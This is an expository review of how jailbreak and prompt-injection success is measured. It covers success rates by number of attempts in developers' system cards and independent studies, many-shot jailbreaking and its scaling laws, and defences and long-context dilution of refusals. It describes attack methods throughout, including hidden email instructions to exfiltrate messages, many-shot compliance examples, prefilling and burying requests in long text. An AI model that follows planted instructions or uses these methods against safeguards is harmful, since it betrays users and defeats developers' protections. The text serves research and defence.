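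Readers need to know the judge's exact version, instructions and threshold, and how often it wrongly flags answers like those in the experiment. Nguyen and colleagues advise testing the whole procedure, including the step that picks the most harmful-looking answer out of many, because that step tends to select answers the judge has wrongly rated as harmful. Researchers should also disclose when the same model guides the attack and scores the result.

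The number of requests limits precision, even if each request gets more attempts. With 50 requests, a measured rate of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, whether each request had ten attempts or 10,000. Reports should label forecasts as forecasts and state the largest number of attempts actually made and the assumed distribution. Publishing the number of attempts and successes for every request is most useful, because anyone can then calculate ASR@N for any smaller $N$ and compare two models at the same number of attempts.

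## Attempt-by-attempt results for models released in 2025 and 2026

Many of the attack success rates cited so far come from models that developers have since replaced. For newer models, the main source is the system card, in which a developer describes a model's safety tests at release. In early 2026, VentureBeat compared the system cards for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 and found that only Anthropic's gave success rates by number of attempts. Most of those rates are for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

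### Prompt injection and harmful requests

The victim of a prompt injection is usually the user, unlike in most jailbreaks, where the user wants the harmful answer. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 gives the example of an agent that has to summarise an email containing hidden instructions to send out the company's recent internal messages. The attack succeeds if the agent sends them.

A model can recognise many harmful requests from their content, but an instruction to forward a message is harmless when the user gives it and harmful when a stranger has hidden it in a web page. The agent has to track where each instruction came from, and it should carry on with the user's task rather than refuse. A low success rate for prompt injection is therefore weak evidence that a model refuses harmful requests well.

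Repetition also works differently because an attacker who can't see the result will find it hard to revise a failed attack, but can reach many agents with one page. An injection that works 0.2% of the time would take over about 20 of every 10,000 agents that read it.

The statistics of repeated attempts still apply. Each attempt is one run of the agent with one planted text, and a scenario takes the place of a request.

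### The 63% figure for Claude Opus 4.5

The most widely quoted figures come from the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, which Gray Swan built from attacks that people had submitted to an online contest, keeping those that worked on several models. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the success rate on Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, copied the values for two competitors from Anthropic's chart. The success rate rose from 12.5% with one attempt to 92.0% with 100 on Gemini 3 Pro, and from 12.6% to 87.8% on GPT-5.1.

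If attacks on Opus 4.5 had been equally likely to succeed in every scenario, a 4.7% chance per attempt would have given about a 38% chance of at least one success after ten independent attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rate after 100 attempts was much lower, at 63%, because attacks kept failing in some scenarios.

The 63% probably includes attacks by users as well as hidden instructions, although press reports described it all as prompt injection. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 has one chart for hidden instructions alone and another that adds jailbreaks and direct injection, where the user tries to override the developer's rules. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic reported a 16.5% success rate against Opus 4.5 after 100 attempts, counting only hidden instructions and after correcting the grading. The corrections may explain part of the difference, but most of it is more likely due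 to the kinds of attack counted.

On the corrected version, Opus 4.6 scored 14.8% after 100 attempts, or 21.7% with extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before it acts. Anthropic later retired the benchmark because its models did too well for the results to distinguish between them, so there is no Opus 5 figure to compare with the 63%.

### Attackers that adapt

A fixed collection of attacks can make a model look safer than it is, because a real attacker can write new ones. Anthropic therefore also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves its attacks through search, reinforcement learning and human advice. It makes 200 attempts at each scenario. The rates below are for models with extended thinking and without extra safeguards:

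| Setting and system card | Model | One attempt | At least one success in 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graphical interface, Opus 4.5 card | Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Graphical interface, Opus 4.6 card | Opus 4.5 | 28.0% | 78.6% |
| Graphical interface, Opus 4.6 card | Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Graphical interface, Opus 5 card | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 50.0% |
| Graphical interface, Opus 5 card | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 7.1% |
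| Coding, Opus 4.6 card | Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Coding, Opus 5 card | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 57.5% |
| Coding, Opus 5 card | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 32.5% |

(In the Opus 5 card, the figure for one attempt is an average over all 200.)

The first two rows both show Opus 4.5. The model had resisted every attack on a graphical interface, where an agent looks at the screen and clicks, so Gray Swan supplied a stronger version of Shade. The success rate after 200 attempts then rose from zero to 78.6%, so the earlier result had reflected the limits of the attacker as much as the strength of the model.

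The coding results need the same caution, because the two cards don't test both models with the same attacker. The attack success rate was zero for Opus 4.6 and 57.5% for the later Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 may have been easier to attack, or the attacker, Shade, may have improved, since for the Opus 5 card it had practised on the same 40 coding scenarios with earlier models. Comparisons within one card are the safest, and in the Opus 5 card, Opus 5 resisted attacks far better than Opus 4.8 in both settings.

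The graphical-interface test in the Opus 5 card had 14 scenarios, and the percentages in the Opus 4.6 card are consistent with 14 as well. With that few, each additional scenario in which the attack succeeds raises the rate by about 7 percentage points. Anthropic warns that the Opus 4.6 test used simplified scenarios in which the agent could always find the planted text, so it expects lower attack success rates in real use.

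In such a small test, successes can be very unevenly spread across scenarios. The 0.54% for Opus 5 is about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one of the 14 scenarios, where the attacker succeeded about 7% of the time. In coding, about 45 successes came from 13 of the 40 scenarios. If all 40 had been equally hard, about 27 would have had at least one success.

Extra safeguards helped less against a persistent attacker than against a single attempt. On Opus 4.6 they cut the success rate for one attempt from 17.8% to 9.7%, but the share of scenarios with at least one success in 200 attempts fell only from 78.6% to 57.1%, which would be a drop from 11 scenarios to 8. Halving a scenario's success probability only doubles the number of attempts an attacker can expect to need, and 200 is usually more than enough when each attempt has a chance of several percent. On Opus 4.8 fewer attempts succeeded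 with safeguards on, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from seven to eight, probably by chance.

Anthropic's browser tests allow only ten attempts per scenario. For the Opus 4.6 system card, the company ran its own attacks on 389 scenarios, and they succeeded in 2.06% of them when the model used extended thinking. It later switched to 129 scenarios with attacks by professional testers. Without safeguards, these attacks succeeded in 81 scenarios against Opus 4.8 and 11 against Opus 5. With safeguards that check what the agent reads and what it is about to do, they succeeded in one scenario against Opus 4.8 and none against Opus 5.

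The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on that last result. With no successes in 129 scenarios, the success rate across similar scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The result is also little evidence of how often an attacker who makes 200 attempts would succeed.

Extended thinking had no consistent effect. On Opus 4.8 without safeguards, it lowered the rate per attempt in coding from 17.44% to 7.03% but raised it in the browser from 17.8% to 31.5%.

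### One set of attacks on several companies' models

Anthropic now reports results on the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark instead of ART. Gray Swan built IPI with the British and American governments' AI testing bodies and several developers. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. The attacks again came from a public contest and were chosen because they worked on several models. The last column below shows the calculated result of 15 independent attempts if every scenario were equally hard.

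| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | If all scenarios were equally hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

One attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's most capable GPT-5.6 model, was more likely to succeed than 15 attempts on Opus 5. The attack success rate on Sol was about 15 times the rate on Opus 5 for one attempt and about 10 times for 15 attempts. Two smaller GPT-5.6 models were more vulnerable than Sol, with success rates of 30.4% and 43.9% within 15 attempts, and Meta's Muse Spark was slightly less vulnerable, at 16.5%.

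These figures are better than the Shade results for comparing companies because every model faced the same collection of attacks. Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some, and that would favour its competitors. But the attacks are fixed, and an attacker who studied Opus 5 in particular would probably do better than 2.0%. Anthropic excludes Gemini 3.1 Pro from direct comparison because Gray Swan made it one of the contest's targets.

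The 2.0% for Opus 5 isn't comparable with the series of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% for Opus 4.5, because the scenarios, attacks and number of attempts are all different. Later editions of the same benchmark may not be comparable either, since Gray Swan plans to add new scenarios every quarter.

### Harmful requests in developers' own tests

Among developer tests, the one in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is closest to the earlier experiments on harmful requests. Each attempt is a whole conversation in which an automated attacker reads the model's answers and changes its approach over several turns. When the attacker is allowed $n$ attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The share of passes is therefore one minus the attack success rate after $n$ attempts.

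OpenAI ran this test without its production safeguards and with attackers it had not used in training. It plots the results against the number of attempts but gives no values in its commentary, stating only that Astra did better than earlier models. It also describes Astra as more robust over longer sequences of actions. It reports prompt injection results only as averages per query, with 99.79% of indirect attacks failing against Astra and 96.23% against its predecessor.

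Anthropic's card for Opus 5 also includes a repeated test of harmful requests, but gives only the average. The company sent the model 61 malicious coding requests ten times each, and the model refused 89.00% of the time, so about 67 of the 610 runs were not refusals. Those runs could all have come from seven requests, or every request could have had at least one. The share of requests with a non-refusal in ten tries could therefore be anywhere from 11% to 100%. The non-refusals were not necessarily all harmful.

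The Opus 4.5 card also has some evidence on shallow alignment. When Anthropic prefilled the start of an answer, attempts to get help with weapons of mass destruction consistently failed. Attempts to get less dangerous material rarely worked, and those that did usually produced only a few words before the model refused. This suggests that Opus 4.5 was much better at recovering from a harmful opening than the open models in FAR.AI's tests, though Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it made.

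A search in October 2026 found no figures broken down by number of attempts for the newer Claude Opus 5.5, and no test in which a developer tried harmful requests at different context lengths.

### An independent test of Claude models

The most detailed figures on harmful requests to recent models come from outside the companies. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Franco, of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used four kinds of automated attack on Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 through an API, with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Tree search tries several rewritten requests over up to three rounds and develops the most promising. Iterative rewriting revises the request after each refusal, for up to 12 rounds. Persuasion reframes the request once, without using the model's answers. The fourth kind applies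 six fixed disguises, such as encoding the text.

Five judge models from different companies reviewed every answer that a first scorer had flagged, and an answer counted as a success only if at least four of them confirmed it. This panel replaced an earlier panel of three, in which one judge had confirmed 99% to 100% of the flagged answers.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
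| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Iterative rewriting | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

Franco tested iterative rewriting on only part of the list, and on a different part for each model. Franco also used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which may partly explain Fable 5.1's higher rates.

Franco counts one complete attack on one request as an attempt. A tree search sends several prompts, so 8.52% is not the chance that a single answer is harmful. The study also doesn't show what thousands of tries would achieve. Franco concludes that further rounds add little because about half of the successful tree searches on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 succeeded in the first round. But three rounds are too few to settle that, since Best-of-N success rates also rose fastest at the start and kept rising up to 10,000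 attempts.

Part of Fable 5's advantage came from empty replies, which can't count as harmful. It gave some answer in only 56.1% of the tree-search and persuasion attacks, against 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Among answered attacks, tree search succeeded about equally often on Fable 5 (9.7%) and Opus 4.8 (10.1%), but persuasion still succeeded less often on Fable 5 (0.7% against 3.1%). Franco takes the tree-search result to mean that Fable 5 mostly declines more often and is no harder to jailbreak once it answers. The requests that Fable 5 answered may differ from those that Opus 4.8 answered, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

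Success rates also varied widely by topic. Across tree search and persuasion, attacks involving cybersecurity requests succeeded 9.24% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.28% on Fable 5. Fable 5 was the weakest of the three models on misinformation, where attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time.

Franco read a sample of the Fable 5.1 answers that all five judges had called harmful after a persuasion attack. Roughly a fifth opened with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing, and then supplied what was requested. So in the simple model of repeated attempts, $g$, the chance that an answer turns harmful after a refusing opening, is not always zero. A judge that reads only the first lines of an answer would miss these cases.

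## Prompts filled with many example dialogues

Many-shot jailbreaking places dozens or hundreds of invented examples of compliance before the harmful question. This makes the prompt very long, but one attempt may be enough. Best-of-N jailbreaking relies on asking many times and automated rewriting on asking more skilfully, usually with short prompts.

Anthropic reported in its post *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2 April 2024) that it had already briefed other developers about the attack and put mitigations in place on its own systems. The attack had only recently become practical, because the largest context windows had grown from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million during 2023.

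### Results on Claude 2.0 and models of its time

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, ran most of their tests on Claude 2.0. A model without refusal training wrote the example dialogues, and the researchers sent each set, followed by a new harmful question, as a single message. Ordinary chat websites don't let users insert an invented history in this form, so the standard attack needs an API. A classifier built on Claude 2.0 separated refusals from harmful answers, with about 98% accuracy on 2,000 cases that people had labelled. The share of harmful answers rose with the number of examples:

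| Examples in the prompt | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The attack almost never worked with eight example dialogues, so a test that stopped there would have missed the vulnerability. Success rates were still rising at the longest prompts, which had nearly 70,000 tokens.

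The examples didn't have to match the topic of the final question. When that question was about deception, a mix of examples from all the other categories worked about as well as examples of deception, but examples of discrimination alone failed. Adding another jailbreak to the prompt reduced the number of examples needed, and Hughes and colleagues later got a similar benefit from Best-of-N.

Anil and colleagues tested five models from four developers (Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B) on yes-or-no questions about psychopathic traits. Each prompt began with example questions that had been given the psychopathic answer. With about 128 examples, all five models gave that answer nearly every time. This is good evidence that models from different developers copy such patterns, but weaker evidence that they would all have written dangerous instructions.

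These results are out of date because developers have replaced all five models. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the attack succeeded on only about 10% of HarmBench requests for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These two models are newer than the five but are also no longer current.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

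In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, give the example of a prompt that lists English words with their French translations, after which the model translates the next English word. Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, reported significant performance gains when prompts contained hundreds or thousands of examples instead of a few. A defence that stopped models learning from long prompts would therefore also remove an ability that users want.

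Anil and colleagues suspected that many-shot jailbreaking relies on the same ability. To study it, they took prepared harmful answers and measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL) that the model assigned to each. For an answer $a$ with tokens $a_1, a_2, \dots$, this is

$$\text{NLL}(a)=-\log P(a\mid\text{prompt})=-\sum_t \log P(a_t\mid\text{prompt},a_{<t}).$$

A lower negative log-likelihood (NLL) means that the model is more likely to give the answer. A probability of 50% corresponds to an NLL of 0.69, and a probability of 1% to 4.6. Researchers can use NLL to detect changes in this probability even when harmful answers are too rare to turn up in a sample.

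On average, the NLL fell with the number of examples $n$ as a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\text{harmful answer}\mid n\text{ examples})\right]=Cn^{-\alpha}+K.$$

Here $K$ is a floor that the NLL approaches as $n$ grows. If $K$ is zero, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes, with an intercept set by $C$ and a downward slope of $\alpha$. (This power law describes the effect of longer prompts. The one that Hughes and colleagues fitted to Best-of-N describes the effect of more attempts.)

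Anil and colleagues also found power laws on six ordinary question-answering benchmarks, which supports a shared mechanism but doesn't prove it. They showed how such a law could arise in a simplified model where one part of the network averages a vector from each example and passes the average on. As the number of examples $n$ grows, the average approaches its long-run value, and the gap between the expected success rate and its limit shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. The exponent for the success rate is always 1 in this model, but larger Claude models had larger exponents. The calculation therefore shows that averaging can produce a power law, but doesn't establish that it does so in Claude.

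The larger exponents also meant that larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given probability of a harmful answer. Making a model more capable could therefore be enough to make this attack easier.

### What safety training changed

The intercept and the slope have very different consequences for safety. If $K$ is zero, the number of examples needed to bring the NLL down to some level $L$ is

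$$n=\left(\frac{C}{L}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

In an invented case, let the target be an NLL of 1, which is a probability of about 37%:

| Model | $C$ | $\alpha$ | Examples needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 10 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Lower intercept | 5 | 0.5 | 25 |
| Higher intercept | 20 | 0.5 | 400 |
| Flatter slope | 10 | 0.25 | 10,000 |

The higher the intercept, the longer the prompt the attack needs. A high intercept may be enough protection if the context window is small, but another jailbreak can lower it again. In this case, halving the slope squares the number of examples the attack needs, and with a slope of zero, extra examples would not help the attacker.

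Anil and colleagues tracked the intercept and slope through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Ordinary safety training raised the intercept but did not reduce the slope. (They describe the intercept as falling in one caption, but harmful answers became less likely, which means a higher negative log-likelihood.) The model therefore became less likely to answer harmful requests made directly, but each further example helped an attacker as much as before.

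They then trained on the attack, using prompts with up to ten harmful examples and a harmless final answer. When they tested the model on prompts with up to 30 examples, the intercept had again risen and the slope was about the same. Reinforcement learning on such prompts had the same effect in a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family. The team concluded that more training of this kind would only increase the number of examples the attack needs, though they did not rule out that a different kind could do better.

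### Content against length

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tested whether harmful examples work best and whether more of them work better, as would be expected if models simply copy the examples. They used 50 clearly harmful requests on open models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with up to 128,000 tokens of context.

When the prompt opened with a malicious instruction, the success rate peaked early, at 512 to 1,024 tokens, then fell, and rose again close to the maximum length. The researchers filled the same 128,000 tokens with 128, 512 or 2,048 examples and got similar curves, so prompt length seemed to matter more than the number of examples.

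The content of the examples made little difference. On the Llama models, harmless question-and-answer pairs worked as well as harmful ones or better. Repeating one pair also worked, as did filling the space with meaningless placeholder text. Unlike Anil and colleagues, Kim and colleagues found no clear benefit from mixing topics. They think this may be because their examples came from public datasets that could have been in the models' training data.

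All these comparisons kept the malicious instruction at the start of the prompt. With a harmless instruction, the models resisted until the prompt approached its maximum length. The filler may therefore have made an existing jailbreak more effective, and the results don't show that harmless text alone would have the same effect at shorter lengths. With 50 requests, differences of several percentage points could also be due to chance.

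Other evidence suggests that content matters, at least in shorter prompts. The discrimination examples failed on Claude 2.0 even though they also made the prompts long. Ackerman and Panickssery gave Llama-3.1-8B long conversations in which the assistant had refused a series of harmful requests, and the model never gave a truly inappropriate answer to the next one. So examples of refusal and examples of compliance had opposite effects within a few thousand tokens. Length may matter more as prompts approach the longest a model can handle.

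Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2025), in *PANDAS*, also found that more examples do not always help. They tried each request three times and counted it as a success if any answer was harmful according to Llama Guard 3. With the plain many-shot attack, the rates on AdvBench were:

| Examples | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | GLM-4-9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 34.2% |
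| 32 | 31.9% | 8.9% | 32.1% |
| 64 | 45.0% | 10.6% | 36.2% |
| 128 | 41.9% | 11.0% | 32.9% |

GLM was about as vulnerable after eight examples as after 128. The small drop for Llama between 64 and 128 examples could be chance, but Ma and colleagues saw a similar drop on HarmBench, and Chen and colleagues also found the highest rate for Llama at 64 examples. Anil and colleagues studied Claude 2.0, so their power law may be a poor guide to how far success rises in other models, such as Llama, which was specifically trained against long-context attacks. The law also describes the probability of prepared answers, which can keep rising after the share of harmful answers has stopped rising.

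### Examples as evidence or as fine-tuning

Some explanations treat the examples as evidence about what kind of assistant the model should imitate. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) proposes that safety training gives the model initial odds in favour of safe behaviour, which each harmful example lowers and each harmless example raises. In this account, examples on different topics overlap less and so add more evidence, which fits the results on Claude 2.0. The proposal is harder to reconcile with Kim and colleagues' finding that harmless examples worked as well as harmful ones.

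If every example added the same amount of evidence, the logarithm of the odds would change in proportion to $n$. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) instead discounts the evidence by a factor $n^{-d}$, so that the total grows as

$$n^{1-d}.$$

With $d=0.5$, an attacker would need four times as many examples to double the evidence. When the number of examples is plotted on a logarithmic scale, the probability of the new behaviour stays low over a wide range and then rises quickly, much as it did in Claude 2.0 after about 16 examples. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) derives a different curve from the same general idea and reports accurate predictions on many-shot jailbreaks, so a power law isn't the only formula that can fit the data.

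Chen and colleagues propose that harmful examples act like a temporary round of fine-tuning on harmful data, one that changes the model's activations and leaves its weights alone. In their approximation, $N$ examples shift the activation $Z(x)$ for a request $x$ by

$$\Delta Z(x)\approx-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta Z(x)\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_i,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the training loss on example $i$, and $\eta$ is the size of the step. The shift points the same way as a small step of real training on the same examples.

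To test whether activations move in this way, the researchers recorded them at the last token of the prompt in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, then plotted them on a map fitted to ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. With one example dialogue, the activations for harmful requests were still in the harmful region. They moved step by step to the harmless side as the number of examples rose to 16.

The drift is a useful observation, but the formula doesn't fully explain it. Dividing the sum by $N$ makes it an average, and an average over similar examples need not grow as more are added. The position on the map isn't enough to predict a refusal either. With 16 examples, Ma and colleagues got harmful answers to only 16% of AdvBench requests from the same Llama model and 7% from the same Qwen model, even with three tries. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different examples, but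 the models apparently refused most requests even though the map would place them among the harmless ones with that many examples.

### Defences that add text to the prompt

Anil and colleagues tested two defences that leave the model unchanged. The first puts 20 harmful questions with refusals before the user's prompt, which lowered the success rate of a prompt with 205 examples from 61% to 54%. The second adds a written warning about jailbreaks before and after the user's prompt, which lowered the rate to 2%. (According to the paper's main text, these figures are for deception requests, but its appendix describes 256 questions from all categories, and 61% is close to the average of the four categories above.) Anil and colleagues did not measure how the warning affects ordinary use, and left this for future work.

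SafeEnd, the defence that Chen and colleagues propose, adds one harmful question and a refusal to it after the user's request. It uses the same question and refusal for every prompt and model. On HarmBench, it reduced the success rate of many-shot jailbreaking from 63.5% to 4.2% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 39.5% to 3.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, and from 10.2% to 4.5% on GPT-4o. The paper reports the undefended rates for Llama and Qwen as results with 32 examples, but elsewhere reports the same numbers for 64 examples on Llama and 256 on Qwen, so they may be the highest rates at any length. With the defence, the rates stayed about as low from 32 to 256 examples.

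The defence had little effect on ordinary use in these tests. Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 78.1 to 77.8, and its refusal rate for harmless requests on the XSTest benchmark rose from 9.0% to 9.2%. On another over-refusal benchmark, Qwen's rate doubled from 1.6% to 3.2%. The extra text added about 0.05 seconds to each answer. By comparison, with a training method called MUSE, many-shot attacks on Llama still succeeded 25.0% of the time, and refusals on XSTest rose to 28.0%.

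The demonstration worked only at the end of the prompt. When Chen and colleagues moved it to the start, the attack still succeeded on 58.0% of requests, and when they moved it to the middle, the attack succeeded on 42.5%. Anil and colleagues also put their 20 refusals at the start, with little effect, while their more successful warning appeared at both the start and the end. The position of safety text seems to matter more than its length.

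Chen and colleagues explain the effect as a second round of temporary fine-tuning that pulls the activation of the request back. That can't be literally true of the request's own tokens, because these models process text from left to right and later text doesn't alter activations at earlier positions. The demonstration must act on the positions after it, where the model generates its answer. A simpler explanation is that the model begins its answer just after processing a refusal.

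The many-shot attacks in these tests were not designed to counter SafeEnd. An attacker who knew about the demonstration could try examples that weaken it. Even at a 4% success rate, an attacker could still succeed by changing the examples and trying again.

### Training on longer attacks

Ackerman and Panickssery combined two defences on Llama-3.1-8B. The first is input cleaning. The service removes the special markers that separate user and assistant turns from the user's text, so the attacker has to imitate them with ordinary characters. The second is fine-tuning on about 4,000 examples, including many-shot attacks that use real or imitation markers and are followed by a proper response. They added normal conversations and number-sequence tasks to protect the model's other abilities.

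They tested 100 requests from each of four datasets, with 48 examples in the prompt (28 for the third dataset). The table shows the share of inappropriate answers according to Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Test set | No defence | Input cleaning | Fine-tuning | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 44% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
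| Insults to the user | 96% | 73% | 0% | 1% |

Input cleaning stopped nearly all the harmful answers but few of the insults. Anil and colleagues had found that changing the speaker labels made attacks on Claude 2.0 more effective, including in a test with insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that their small model had trouble interpreting the imitation markers. If so, cleaning would protect a larger model less. Developers also can't enforce input cleaning once other people run the model on their own computers.

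Fine-tuning made the slope flatter, and on some datasets removed it, which contradicts Anil and colleagues' result. Ackerman and Panickssery credit the imitation markers in their training data. The length of the training prompts may also matter. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on prompts with up to 49 harmful examples (or 65 with insults) and tested up to 48, whereas Anil and colleagues trained on no more than ten and tested up to 30. The newer result therefore doesn't show that the protection extends to much longer attacks. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that, on the first dataset, the fine-tuned model would start to fail at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, which is beyond the 8,192-token context window they used in their tests.

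The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than before and did as well on a task that it could solve only through in-context learning. Its average score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 7.85 to 7.73 out of 10, which was not a statistically significant drop. The clearest decline was in long, ordinary conversations, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared pairs of answers and chose the original model's 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 22%. The fine-tuned model's answers were still appropriate but explained less. Training on a larger and more varied set of normal conversations might fix this.

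### How far the first tokens explain the attack

Many-shot prompts very probably lower $r$, the chance that a response opens with a refusal in the simple model of repeated attempts. Chen and colleagues measured a shift in the activations at the end of the prompt, which the model uses to compute its first token. For the yes-or-no questions about psychopathy, the first token is almost the whole answer.

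Anil and colleagues tested for insults with harmless questions, such as one about Cantonese opera, which a model has no reason to refuse. Claude 2.0 gave insulting answers more than half the time after about eight examples. It had learned this manner of answering from the examples, rather than losing a tendency to refuse.

The NLL measurements also suggest that the examples affect more than the opening of the answer. If the examples raised the probability of a compliant first token from 1 in 10,000 to near certainty, the total NLL would fall by about 9.2. In Anil and colleagues' tests of long harmful answers, the totals were several hundred, so even a fall of a few percent is more than the first token could account for. On Ackerman and Panickssery's first dataset, with input cleaning alone, harmful answers became steadily more probable as they added examples, yet the model still responded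 appropriately to 99 of 100 requests at 48 examples.

However, a lower NLL over the whole answer doesn't prove that $h$, the chance of harm after an opening that doesn't refuse, has risen. In most of Anil and colleagues' tests, the same model wrote the examples and the target answers, so part of the drop in NLL may come from the target model learning their style, length and layout. Measuring $h$ would require the prefilling test suggested earlier for long prompts, with the same opening after different numbers of examples.

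## Requests placed in long documents, conversations and agent tasks

Many-shot prompts weaken refusals by giving the model examples of compliance to copy, but refusals can also weaken when the surrounding text is harmless, as in a long document, a long chat or the record of an agent's earlier work. The usual explanation is dilution, meaning that more unrelated text spreads the model's attention more thinly and weakens the signal that would make it refuse.

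### Attention as a fixed budget

Nearly all current language models use a mechanism called attention to bring information from earlier tokens to the position they are working on. For each earlier token $j$, the model computes a score $s_j$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

$$a_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}.$$

Because the total is fixed, every added token takes some attention away from the others. Suppose the harmful words in a prompt together carry 1,000 times the weight of one filler token, where a token's weight is $e^{s_j}$. Among $n$ filler tokens, the harmful words then hold a share of

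$$\frac{1000}{1000+n}.$$

The harmful words would get 50% of the attention among 1,000 filler tokens, 9% among 10,000 and about 1% among 100,000. To keep half among 100,000, they would need 100 times as much weight, which means adding about 4.6 to their attention scores.

In real models, each layer has many attention units, called heads, with separate scores, and some heads may give filler almost no weight. The weight of a filler token also depends on its content and position. A model can also pass conclusions about earlier text to later positions. If the request comes first, the model processes it before any filler, so its activations may already represent the request as harmful, and later positions need only pick up that signal.

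The example also leaves out that the model needs the same words to carry out the request. If 1% of the attention is too little to recognise a request as harmful, it may also be too little to answer it. Dilution therefore helps an attacker only at lengths where the model no longer refuses reliably but can still do the task, so an experiment has to measure both refusals and task performance.

### Harmless text around a harmful request

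Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, tried to separate the two on 80 HarmBench requests. A language model wrote long, harmless passages on the general topic of each request, and the researchers combined these with the request in a single prompt. They recorded a non-refusal rate, the share of answers that did not open with a stock refusal phrase, and an attack success rate, with the HarmBench classifier as the judge. The success rates were:

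| Model | Request alone | With long harmless text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 29% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 58% | 54.5% |

The rise for Gemini is small enough that, with 80 requests, it could be due to chance. Mistral refused less and less as the text grew longer, but its success rate fell slightly.

In the simple model of repeated attempts, the non-refusal rate is roughly $1-r$, the chance of an opening that doesn't refuse. The success rate divided by the non-refusal rate is roughly $h$, the chance of harm after such an opening. Long text thus lowered both $r$ and $h$ in Mistral, which left the success rate nearly unchanged. In Llama the success rate more than doubled, so any loss of ability was much smaller than the loss of refusals. These estimates are rough because the non-refusal rate is measured by checking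 for stock phrases.

The position of the request also mattered. In prompts of 20,000 tokens, Llama's rates of refusals and harmful answers both fell steadily as the researchers moved the request from the start to the end. Qwen refused least, but also gave the fewest harmful answers, when the request was between a quarter and halfway through the prompt, probably because it missed many of those requests. A browser agent based on GPT-4o also complied more often when the harmful task came at the start of its prompt.

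Shah and colleagues suggest that models give more weight to nearby text, and that in safety training a refusal usually comes right after the request. On either explanation, training prepares a model poorly for a long passage between the request and its answer. They recommend that services place the user's request after any long document.

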